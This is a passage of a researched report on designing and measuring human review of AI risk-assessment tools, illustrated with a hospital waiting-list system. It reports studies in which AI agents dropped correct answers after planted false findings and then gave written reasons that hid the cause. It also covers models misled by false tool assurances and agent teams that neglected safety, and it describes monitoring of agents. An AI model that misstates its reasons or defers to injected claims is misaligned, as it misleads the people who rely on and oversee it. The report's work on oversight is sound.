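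Govers and colleagues compared having the AI with not having it, but did not compare early suggestions with late ones. The case for delay therefore rests on what participants said and on the kinds of risk that each source produced. Delay can also fail in practice. Teams often turned to the AI when time was running out, and one participant admitted to being "less critical of what the tool said" at that point. A hospital that delays the suggestions but gives the specialist only ten minutes for the file will gain little from the delay, so the workflow also has to limit each reviewer's workload.

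### Which explanations help

Some explanations increase deference rather than reduce it. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text from a language model may convey more certainty than is warranted, though the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

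In the hiring and lending experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, with a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female", for example. Although this exposed the discrimination, participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Knowing why a tool reached its result does not give the reviewer a reason, or permission, to reject it.

A generated explanation may also leave out what influenced the result. Roy and colleagues tested this with AI agents in place of human reviewers. Each agent answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but abandoned one when it came from an analysis tool that the agent could call.

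In their written reasons, the agents almost never mentioned the conflict and usually cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. This was a small pilot on 20 questions, and the two kinds of finding differed in more than their source. But it suggests that in a risk assessment, a confident sentence in a supplier's brochure could change a generated rating, and the explanation might attribute the new rating to the technical documents.

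A useful explanation includes a specific fact that the reviewer can check. With "Likelihood 2, because nurses can change the order at any time (question 14)", the specialist knows which fact to test and what would follow if it were false. A vague reason, such as "Likelihood 2, because robust human oversight is in place", makes it easy to agree without checking anything.

Comparable incidents can also do this, since they describe failures that have already happened. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 recorded AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It compares features such as the type of technology, the setting and the users, and shows the reviewer which ones match. For a digital wallet, it found a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The products have little in common, but a similar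 leak would be serious for a wallet that stores receipts.

Tang and colleagues asked 21 people with AI experience, mostly students and researchers, to diagram how they would assess a product's risks, then revise the diagram after using RiskLens. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no comparison group, and people who spend an hour or more improving a plan will probably rate it higher even without a tool. Tang and colleagues did not test whether anyone caught more errors.

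RiskLens also shows its own ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency beside each incident, which could anchor the reviewer. An organisation that wants reviewers to learn from the incidents could hide those ratings at first. It also has to give reviewers time to read, because an incident that seems to match the new product may have had a cause that the product doesn't share.

### Warnings, training and cheap checks

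General warnings have a poor record. In a 2018 experiment with the same audit task, Bonner, Majors and Ritter reminded auditors to be sceptical and not to rely on last year's work. The reminder made no difference, even when they added an example from the task. In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but this did not prevent the discrimination.

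The guidance that worked for auditors in 2025 was more specific. It said the firm wanted them to get the direction of each change right and not worry about the exact number, because a risk that has risen calls for more testing and one that has fallen allows for less. This removed much of the effort of choosing between a 4 and a 5, and made clear to auditors that keeping an old rating was not the safe option. With the prefilled form, the guidance raised the number of changed risks they got right from 7.39 to 9.26, close to the result for a blank form.

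The hospital should try giving reviewers a few sentences of guidance, because this takes almost no effort. The evidence comes from one experiment with auditors who averaged little more than a year's experience, and the test of whether guidance helped more with prefilled than with blank forms fell just short of statistical significance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also calls for clear guidelines on when to override the AI, which participants in its study had asked for.

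It is harder to judge whether training reduces deference. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so there is little support here for a general course on AI.

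The cadets did pay more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. A reviewer can use a tool's test record only if the screen shows it, preferably for the kind of case under review. From a record such as "Missed 4 of 20 high-risk health systems", a distrustful reviewer can also see that the tool found the other 16.

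Making verification easy has the widest support. The call workers had access to the correct records, and the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted more errors when correcting them took work. Roy and colleagues cite research in which automation bias grew as checking became more complex. For a risk management tool, this means giving reviewers a link from each answer to its source, a working copy of the product and the name of someone who can settle a factual question. The hospital has to pay for the supplier's demonstration access and keep the links up to date, but without these aids reviewers would spend time searching or skip the check.

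### A new review screen for the hospital

The hospital's original screen shows the form's answers, the tool's list of risks and the forecast score of 8, with an "Agree" button and an override box that requires a paragraph. The new version has three pages, and the specialist must complete each page before opening the next.

| Page | What the specialist sees | What the specialist enters |
|---|---|---|
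| 1 | The form's answers with links to their sources, every unknown answer, and a login for the demonstration version | What could go wrong, with a likelihood and an impact for each risk |
| 2 | The tool's list of risks without ratings, and comparable incidents on request | Any further risks, with ratings |
| 3 | The tool's ratings beside the specialist's, the answer behind each one, and the tool's test record for health systems | A final rating, and one fact checked for each risk |

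On the first page, the answer about nurses changing the order links to the demonstration version with its clock set to Saturday. The specialist finds the lock in two minutes and enters a likelihood of 3 before seeing any suggestion on the page that 2 would be enough. The specialist also has to consider who might be ranked too low before seeing whether the tool covers this.

The third page shows the forecast likelihood of 2 next to the specialist's 3, along with the answer the forecast depends on. The specialist enters "list locks from Friday evening" and keeps the 3. Agreeing with the tool would also have required one line, so overriding it no longer takes more work. A specialist who wants to go below the tool's rating also has to name a checked fact, which gives some protection against undue distrust.

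The medical director sees the specialist's first and final ratings alongside the tool's. The hospital should tell specialists that changing a rating isn't a mistake, or they will learn to defend their first number. If a specialist nearly always changes the rating to match the tool's, the director should ask why. But only seeded cases, which contain known errors, can show whether the specialist is missing anything.

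If the first page adds 20 minutes to each review, the hospital would spend about 13 more hours a year reviewing its 40 systems. It could keep its short review for simple products and use the three pages for those that could harm patients.

When the hospital later extends the waiting-list system to heart surgery, the software will be able to copy the orthopaedic ratings into the new assessment. It should instead leave the rating boxes blank and put the old ratings in a separate tab. At the top of the page, the specialist would read: "For each risk, decide first whether it is higher, lower or the same for heart patients. The exact number matters less."

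## Building the approval workflow

The three-page screen governs how one specialist reads one file. The hospital also has to decide who handles the file before and after that, what each person may change and what stops the file from moving on. For a system at Level III, the workflow could look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they must see | What they may change | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
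| 1. Intake | Project manager | The form and the supplier's documents | Any answer | An answer with neither a source nor the entry "unknown" |
| 2. Fact check | Reviewer | The sources and a working copy of the product | Any answer that proves wrong | No access to the product |
| 3. Score | The tool | The corrected answers | Nothing by hand; a new answer means a new run | An unknown answer that could raise the risk level |
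| 4. Independent review | Reviewer | The evidence first, the tool's ratings last | Risks, ratings and proposed controls | A rating with no checked fact behind it |
| 5. Challenge | Project team | The reviewer's ratings and reasons | Nothing, but it can submit evidence | An objection that nobody has answered |
| 6. Approval | Approver | Both sets of ratings and every open dispute | The scope and the conditions | Missing evidence, or an approver with a stake in the project |
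| 7. Record | Approver | The complete file | Nothing after signing, except dated additions | A missing signature, without which staff get no logins |
| 8. Reassessment | System owner | Changes, complaints, test results and the expiry date | The system's use, but only to restrict or suspend it | An expired approval |

The system owner is the employee responsible for the system in daily use, here the head of the booking office. Once the medical director has cleared a class of products, any product in that class is scored and then recorded with no step in between.

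The fact check comes before the score because the tool adds up whatever is on the form. If the specialist found the weekend lock afterwards, someone would have to rerun the tool, and everyone who had seen the first score would remember it. Anyone who finds an error later corrects the answer on the form and reruns the tool instead of typing in a new score, so the file shows which fact changed the score.

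The surgery department has, say, five working days to challenge the specialist's ratings. If it thinks a likelihood of 3 is too high, it can send evidence such as the nurses' rota or a test result, and the specialist must answer in writing. If the department doesn't reply by the deadline, the specialist's rating stands, so the department gains nothing by staying silent.

### Assumptions that undermine the design

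An organisation can follow every step and still get no real review. In its 2025 report on human oversight, the EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about the people who oversee automated systems. The report's examples are mostly decisions about people, such as exam grades and unemployment support, so they are only analogies for approving software. But the hospital could easily make several of the same mistakes.

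The people in an approval workflow may not have the authority to decide. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. A hospital specialist who reviews files needs the power to stop a file from going forward.

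People can also have a formal power to override a tool but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. To guard against such interference by managers, the hospital could send each override directly to the medical director, bypassing the specialist's manager.

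The EDPS also warns against treating human review as a remedy for a defective tool. Managers who expect reviewers to catch a tool's errors may put off testing and repairing it, even though the errors may be too subtle for a trained reviewer to notice. Before designing the review, the hospital should therefore use the tool's test record to decide whether it is good enough.

### One reviewer or two

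A second reviewer can work in sequence, seeing the first reviewer's decision and then confirming or disputing it, or in parallel, with both assessing the case without knowing the other's view. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable when there is time for deliberation, and parallel review better at preventing the first judgement from biasing the second. For the hospital, parallel review has the same advantage as rating a risk before seeing the tool's score.

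Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of high-risk cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers working in parallel both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. That figure is optimistic, because two clinicians who read the same form will probably believe the same false answer. A second reviewer adds more by examining something different. The clinical safety specialist could try the product while a data engineer inspects the records it uses.

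Two full reviews take twice as long as one, so most organisations should keep them for their highest risk levels. In a follow-up checklist, EDPS (2026) similarly recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows lighter methods where it is low.

Before the first dispute, the hospital should decide who breaks ties. If the reviewers disagree about a fact, they should test it. If they agree on the facts but rate the likelihood differently, the approver should see both ratings, choose one and give a reason. The approver should not average the ratings, because a 2 and a 4 would become a 3, which neither reviewer believes is right.

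### A committee or a named approver

A committee can bring a wider range of knowledge to a case than one person can. The EDPS describes a proposal for involving several people in oversight to reduce individual bias, although it adds that this does not guarantee greater competence. But in a committee of nine, each member can assume that someone else has read the supplier's documents. The hospital can get most of the benefit by having the committee scrutinize the file and record its objections, while the medical director alone signs the approval. If the director approves a system despite an objection, the record should include the reason.

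The approver should not come from the project team or have a budget or bonus that depends on the launch. Complete independence is rarely possible, since the medical director also wants shorter waiting lists. The hospital can at least make sure the specialist doesn't report to the surgery manager, and can show its board every case in which the director overruled the specialist.

The proposal the EDPS describes also includes limited terms or rotation for people in oversight roles, so that they do not grow too close to those they oversee. Rotation moves experienced people out of the role, and a hospital with one specialist has nobody to rotate. It could instead exchange a few files a year with another hospital for review.

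### Two hundred hours for 400 cases

A single hospital that assesses 40 systems a year can manage with one specialist. A central team that serves many hospitals might receive 400 assessments a month. If each takes 45 minutes to review, the team needs 300 hours of reviewer time a month. Two reviewers with 100 hours each can properly review 266 assessments, which leaves 134 without a proper review.

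To compare the remedies, suppose that 20 of the 400 systems are high risk and that the tool has rated all 20 too low. A full review catches 60% of them, while a review cut to 30 minutes catches 30%. Suppose also that audits have shown a high-risk rate of 0.5% among the 134 systems with the lowest scores, or fewer than one high-risk system a month.

| Remedy | High-risk systems caught | Going live unnoticed | Still waiting |
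|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a third reviewer with 100 hours | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear the 134 lowest-scoring cases automatically | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Review 266 cases chosen at random and queue the rest | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Rush all 400 in 30 minutes each | 6 | 14 | 0 |

Adding staff is the simplest remedy, but a third reviewer brings the total to exactly 300 hours, which leaves no time for holidays, disputes or second reviews.

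**A narrower scope** works about as well and doesn't require hiring anyone. But it depends on the audits, and a team that hasn't done them doesn't know whether the 134 cases contain one dangerous system or ten. That team could instead give simple products a 15-minute review. It could then do 200 short reviews and 200 full ones in 200 hours.

**A queue** prevents unreviewed systems from going live, which is why so few high-risk ones get through in the first month. But it grows by 134 cases a month, so after six months it holds about 800 and a new case waits three months. Departments that wait that long will look for ways around the process, so a queue suits a temporary peak better than a permanent shortage. The team should take the cases with the highest scores first.

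**Rushing** is the worst choice on these figures. To match the narrower scope, a 30-minute review would have to catch 58% of high-risk cases, almost as many as a full review. This is unlikely because hurried reviewers will probably skip the slowest checks, such as trying the product. The EDPS also cites aviation research finding that time pressure can worsen automation bias.

When reviewers rush, the organisation also can't tell which systems were properly checked, because all 400 files carry a reviewer's name. Under the other remedies, the team knows which systems no person has reviewed and can restrict them or examine them first after an incident.

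### Approvals without real checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a documented case of people approving automated output without checking it, though it concerned welfare debts rather than AI risk. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

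The EDPS concludes that staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so. If so, more training or a better override button would probably have helped little while the targets stayed in place. Judging reviewers by the number of files they close gives them a similar reason not to examine them.

In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a start-up that automates security certification, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Fortune (2026) also mentions allegations that Delve cut corners. The accusations remain unproven.

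Delve disputes the claims. It attributes similarities between its reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and material taken out of context, The Tech reports in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve has offered all its customers free new audits, according to Infinity Compliance.

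Even if the accusations prove false, they expose a risk for buyers. IANS notes that companies that relied on a flawed certification may be liable. A reviewer should therefore treat a certificate as a claim by the supplier. For the waiting-list system, the specialist could pick two controls from the supplier's security report, such as the removal of former employees' accounts, and ask for last month's evidence of each.

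### Can a second AI do the checking?

A team that is short of reviewers may want a second language model to check the first one's assessment. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat findings from another tool. They gave models short pieces of computer code and asked whether each was vulnerable to attack. The code came with notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. They added false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that an existing check was missing or did not work. A model could refute either kind by reading the code.

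False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable pieces of code with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances. Detection fell by 19 percentage points in the two worst-affected models, while a few models were hardly affected. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations. The DeepSeek model even became better at recognising safe code, apparently because an alarm prompted it to look for the check and find it, whereas an assurance gave it a reason to stop looking.

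This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, where a false clearance often relies on a reassuring statement such as "nurses can change the order at any time".

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims to verify, the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 64% to 82%. On new code, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then judged the code using a list of the claims it had refuted. In a test on unseen code, this raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The rate for a second model, from Alibaba, rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

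The study covered only models from four companies and only code, which is unusually easy to check claims against. A model cannot find the weekend lock if the documents do not mention it.

Several AI agents can also neglect a danger that one agent would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The job went either to one agent or to a manager agent that divided it among eight others. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

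With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's safety gap was only 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

Adding reviewer agents did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, found fewer harms and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for news recommendations.

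The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks, so nobody knows whether this remedy would work for agents that review risk assessments.

Given these results, a second AI can look for objections, but its agreement should not replace a reviewer's signature. The hospital could have it check each reassuring claim separately against the source documents and mark the claim "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unclear". The specialist would investigate the contradicted and unclear claims and test some of the confirmed ones. These tests would still be needed if the second AI came from another company, because the two models may share mistakes, as in Sánchez's experiment.

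If the AI's search saved reviewers ten minutes a case, the central team's two reviewers could handle 342 cases a month instead of 266. The team would first have to test whether the reviewers still caught as many high-risk cases.

### The approval record

The record has to let someone who was not involved see what the reviewer believed before the tool could influence them, and why the approver accepted the risk. The hospital's could read as follows:

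| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Waiting-list ranking system, with the version numbers of the product and of the risk management tool |
| Tool's score | 12 out of 25 for the full waiting list (likelihood 3, impact 4), Level III. Forecast with all controls working: 8 (likelihood 2, impact 4) |
| Reviewer's prior judgement | Likelihood 3, impact 4, entered before the tool's ratings appeared |
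| Reviewer's final judgement | Likelihood 3, impact 4 |
| Reason for overriding the forecast likelihood | The tool assumed that nurses could change the order at any time. The list locked at weekends. The supplier has removed the lock, and a nurse moved a patient on a Saturday to confirm it. But the nurse's new check caught only 12 of 20 test cases, and a likelihood of 2 requires at least 76%. |
| Reason for agreeing with the impact | An orthopaedic consultant examined three past cases of long delay. Two of the patients permanently lost some movement. |
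| Unknown | Which hospitals' records the supplier used to train the model. The worst plausible answer would not change the risk level. |
| Decision | Approved for orthopaedic surgery only. The medical director accepts the residual risk because urgent patients should be seen sooner and staff can return to the old list within a day. |
| Conditions before launch | The specialist confirms that the software flags thin records anywhere on the list. |
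| Conditions after launch | The nurse repeats the test with 50 cases by 31 March 2027. If the nurse's calls fall two weeks behind, the booking office returns to the old list. |
| Approval date and expiry | 14 December 2026 to 14 June 2027. If nobody renews the approval, the booking office returns to the old list. |
| Earlier reassessment | A new supplier model, use in another specialty, a change to how the software flags records, or three complaints about the order from patients or family doctors |
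| Signatures | The clinical safety specialist for the facts and ratings, and the medical director for the decision |

Because the approval expires, whoever wants to keep using the system must justify renewing it. Without an expiry date, the approval would continue until somebody noticed a problem. The complaints trigger follows the EDPS's advice to collect feedback from the people affected, who may see faults that no reviewer can. A family doctor, for instance, would know that a patient with little on record is getting worse.

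The reviewer must record a reason for agreeing with the tool's impact rating as well as for overriding its likelihood rating. In its advice on training, the EDPS mentions explanations only for outputs that a reviewer rejects. If a workflow required explanations only for rejections, agreeing with the tool would be easier than rejecting its output.

Many reviewers would object that requiring written reasons leads to boilerplate. Someone with a full queue will soon paste "reviewed, no concerns" into every file, which makes a careless approval look careful. At two minutes each, writing reasons for the central team's 266 monthly reviews would also take almost nine hours, enough time for 12 more full reviews.

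Reviewers are less likely to reuse a stock reason if they must record a fact they checked instead of an opinion. A sentence such as "An orthopaedic consultant examined three past cases" applies to one file, so software can flag it if it appears in 50 others. A determined reviewer could still have a language model write a different reason for each file. To catch this, the medical director can pick a few records each month and repeat the check the reviewer named, starting with a call to the consultant.

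## Measuring whether human review works

An approval record can show that a reviewer checked a file, but not how many dangerous files the same reviewer has let through. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the tool's output. On its own it reveals very little. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 systems and gets 50 wrong, and reviewers override 40 of the scores:

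| What the reviewers overrode | Errors caught | Sound scores spoiled | Wrong scores at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong scores | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Half wrong, half sound | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Only sound scores | 0 | 40 | 90 |

The override rate is 4% in every row. In the middle row, the reviewers leave as many wrong scores as there would be without review. A rate close to zero is just as ambiguous. It may mean the system works very well or that people rely on it too much, as the law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

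The override rate is more useful when the organisation knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. If the tool made 50 errors and reviewers overrode it 40 times, they caught at most 80% of the errors, whereas five overrides would mean they caught at most 10%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing.

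### What to measure instead

The most important measure is the detection rate, but it needs a companion. A reviewer who rejected every score would catch every error, so Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, advise organisations to count false alarms as well. For a risk management tool, these are wrongful overrides, in which a reviewer replaces a sound score with a wrong one. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard index of how well someone tells errors from sound work:

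d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of sound scores has a d′ of 1.90. One who catches 80% but wrongly overrides 20% has a d′ of 1.68. The second reviewer is, if anything, slightly worse at telling wrong scores from sound ones, and catches more errors by objecting more often. A hospital that fears false clearances might still prefer that reviewer, but among 950 sound scores it would have to accept 190 wrongful overrides instead of about 48.

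Time per case helps explain changes in the other figures. If the median review falls from 45 minutes to 20 and the detection rate also drops, the hospital should check the workload before questioning the reviewers' skill. For a monitor on a live system, the time should be measured until someone has stopped the harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an AI agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

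The last measure is the number of false clearances discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record of defects in AI-generated research work. It would cover what kind of human review each output had, how much AI assisted the reviewer, how severe the defect was and how long it took to surface. This evidence comes from real cases but arrives late, and a year in which no false clearances are found may only mean that nobody looked for them.

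### Building a seeded case

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. Seeded cases, which are known errors placed in the queue, make it possible to estimate this. Airport security and clinical laboratories in the United States already have to pass comparable tests. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies.

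The hospital first chooses the errors it most needs its specialist to catch, because the result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. These might include false answers on the form, ratings that the evidence contradicts, and dangers missing from the tool's list. The last kind is easy to neglect and may be the hardest to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, meaning information removed from the paper. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but the hospital can learn whether its specialist misses omissions only if the test includes them.

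For each case, the hospital takes a past file that experts have examined thoroughly, changes one fact and adjusts whatever depends on it. The specialist must be able to discover the error, so if the form wrongly states that nurses can change the order at weekends, the specialist needs a demonstration version that still locks the order at weekends. A second expert then confirms that a careful reviewer could find the error and that the file contains no others.

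That check is worth the time. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts a language model's ratings of teaching videos, on a scale of 1 to 5, after altering 34 of the ratings by at least two points. They had to discard eight of the 34 because the experts had no clear consensus on the right rating or because finding the error required outside knowledge. The experts flagged 44% of the remaining errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They flagged 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A hospital could therefore raise or lower its measured detection rate by changing the size of the errors it plants, so it should match the sizes of the errors its tool really produces.

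A seeded case must also look genuine. Many airports use software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 such images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The hospital can mix its seeded files with real ones, ask a colleague to pick them out, and rebuild any the colleague recognises.

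It also needs sound files with known answers, since without them it cannot count wrongful overrides.

### What 30 cases can settle

If reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeded errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. This is precise enough to reject both a plan based on a 90% detection rate and the suspicion that reviewers catch almost no errors. At the earlier costs of $600 for a review and $200,000 for a false clearance, review would pay for itself when the chance that a case is high risk exceeds a threshold somewhere between 0.4% and 0.7%. The hospital can confidently keep reviewing cases with a 1% chance of being high risk, but the test is not precise enough to show whether it should review cases with a 0.5% chance.

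Thirty cases are too few to rank two reviewers or to show that a training course worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, an organisation would need about 150 seeded errors before the course and 150 after. Gan and Gan estimate that even a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25, larger than the gap between the two reviewers above. Using 400 sound cases instead cuts the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare wrongful overrides.

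### Running the test in normal work

The quickest way to run the test is to give reviewers a batch of seeded files in one afternoon, but this will probably overstate how well they do in routine work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 images in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average.

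Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer in routine work. Half the images in the test session showed cancer, compared with about 1% in routine work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but performance in a test session is still a poor guide to performance in routine work.

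The central team with 400 assessments a month could add five files with seeded errors and five without errors each month, reaching the 30 seeded errors it needs in six months. At 45 minutes each, the ten files would take seven and a half of the team's 200 hours a month. A hospital with 40 assessments a year cannot do this, because 30 seeded errors would nearly double the specialist's work and make errors common. It can instead hold a test session and treat the result as optimistic, or pool live tests with other hospitals.

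Seeded files must never reach a real project. Evans and colleagues gave their cases invented names, numbers and histories and blocked them from the official results. They told a radiologist that a case was seeded only when the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. The hospital could reserve a range of file numbers that its system cannot issue logins for. A colleague would play the project manager and the supplier, so that the specialist's questions do not reach the real manager or supplier. Someone outside the review team would keep the list of seeded files and remove them before they reach the medical director, the approval statistics or any data the tool learns from.

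All 14 radiologists had given written consent. The hospital should also tell its specialists that seeded cases exist, roughly how many to expect and what it will do with the results. It should reveal each seeded case after the specialist has made a decision. Reviewers who know about the tests may take more care, which is one reason *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives for expecting such tests to overstate real detection. Secret tests would avoid some of this overstatement, but staff who discovered them would have good reason to distrust the hospital when it next asked them to be candid about a mistake.

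Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Such a rule is harder to justify for two reviewers who have seen 15 seeded errors each. With a sample that small, the results are better used to judge the workflow than the individual reviewers.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people sorted images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. A third of the images were extra ones with known answers, and participants received feedback on those. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers among the other images but raised more false alarms. A hospital could use frequent seeded cases with immediate feedback as training, but it should not assume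 that the detection rate will stay the same when the seeding stops.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Seeded cases in the reviewers' queue cannot show what the tool clears alone. For that, experts have to audit real clearances, and a sample spread evenly over them finds few errors. Suppose a tool has cleared 2,000 systems, and 12 of them are in fact high risk:

| Group | Systems | High-risk systems | Expected in an even sample of 200 | Expected with 100 from each group |
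|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the cut-off | 200 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| All other clearances | 1,800 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The even sample has more than a one in four chance of finding no errors. Taking half the audits from scores near the cut-off finds more than three times as many errors for the same work, and gives the organisation enough examples to see what goes wrong.

The raw result of the uneven sample would be misleading, however, because four errors in 200 audits is 2%, while the true rate is 0.6%. To correct this, the organisation counts each error as one divided by its chance of selection. Auditors examined one in two of the systems near the cut-off, so each error there counts as two. They examined one in 18 of the others, so each of those errors counts as 18. Four errors near the cut-off and none elsewhere give an estimate of eight errors in total. One error elsewhere would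 raise it to 26. Over many audits the estimates average 12, the true number, but any single estimate can be far from it. The correction works only if the auditors choose at random within each group. Riz à Porta and colleagues used a similar correction after deliberately oversampling the X-ray images that screeners had missed.

Even if an audit of 100 ordinary clearances finds no errors, up to about 3% of ordinary clearances, or 54 systems, could still be high risk by the rule of three. Oversampling near the cut-off is therefore good for finding errors and adjusting the cut-off, but an organisation that has to prove its clearances are safe needs to audit many more systems far from the cut-off.

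Those audits also cover dangers the tool cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met their target through AI-directed review alone, and 27 met it when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

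In May 2026 the EDPS turned its earlier report on oversight into a self-assessment list, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions whose systems affect individuals, and states that it is not a formal compliance test. Most of it would also suit the review of a risk management tool, but the evidence behind the items varies:

| Item | What the EDPS recommends | Basis |
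|---|---|---|
| Oversight metrics | Track measures such as error detection and override frequency, and report them to management | Judgement |
| Injected anomalies | Regularly introduce false cases and record how accurately and quickly staff respond | Partly experimental: known cases with feedback changed what people caught in the blood-cell study |
| Sampled logs | Audit a set share of decisions, such as 10%, with different outcomes represented | Statistical theory for random sampling, judgement for the 10% |
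| Work without the tool | Periodically test decisions made without its support | Observational studies of skill loss |
| Rotation | Move staff between tasks so that they do not become habituated | Judgement |
| Workload quotas | Set a maximum for each shift | Indirect: aviation research on time pressure, with judgement for the number |
| Authority to halt | Let operators stop the entire system without fear of reprisal | Judgement |

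An item that rests on judgement can still be right. A reviewer who has found a systemic fault should clearly be able to stop the system, and no experiment is needed to show that. The 10% sample is more doubtful, because precision depends mainly on the number of audits, not the percentage, and 10% of the hospital's annual assessments is four files.

The case for working without the tool comes largely from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was observational, a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. The study also does not show that periodic tests prevent such a fall.

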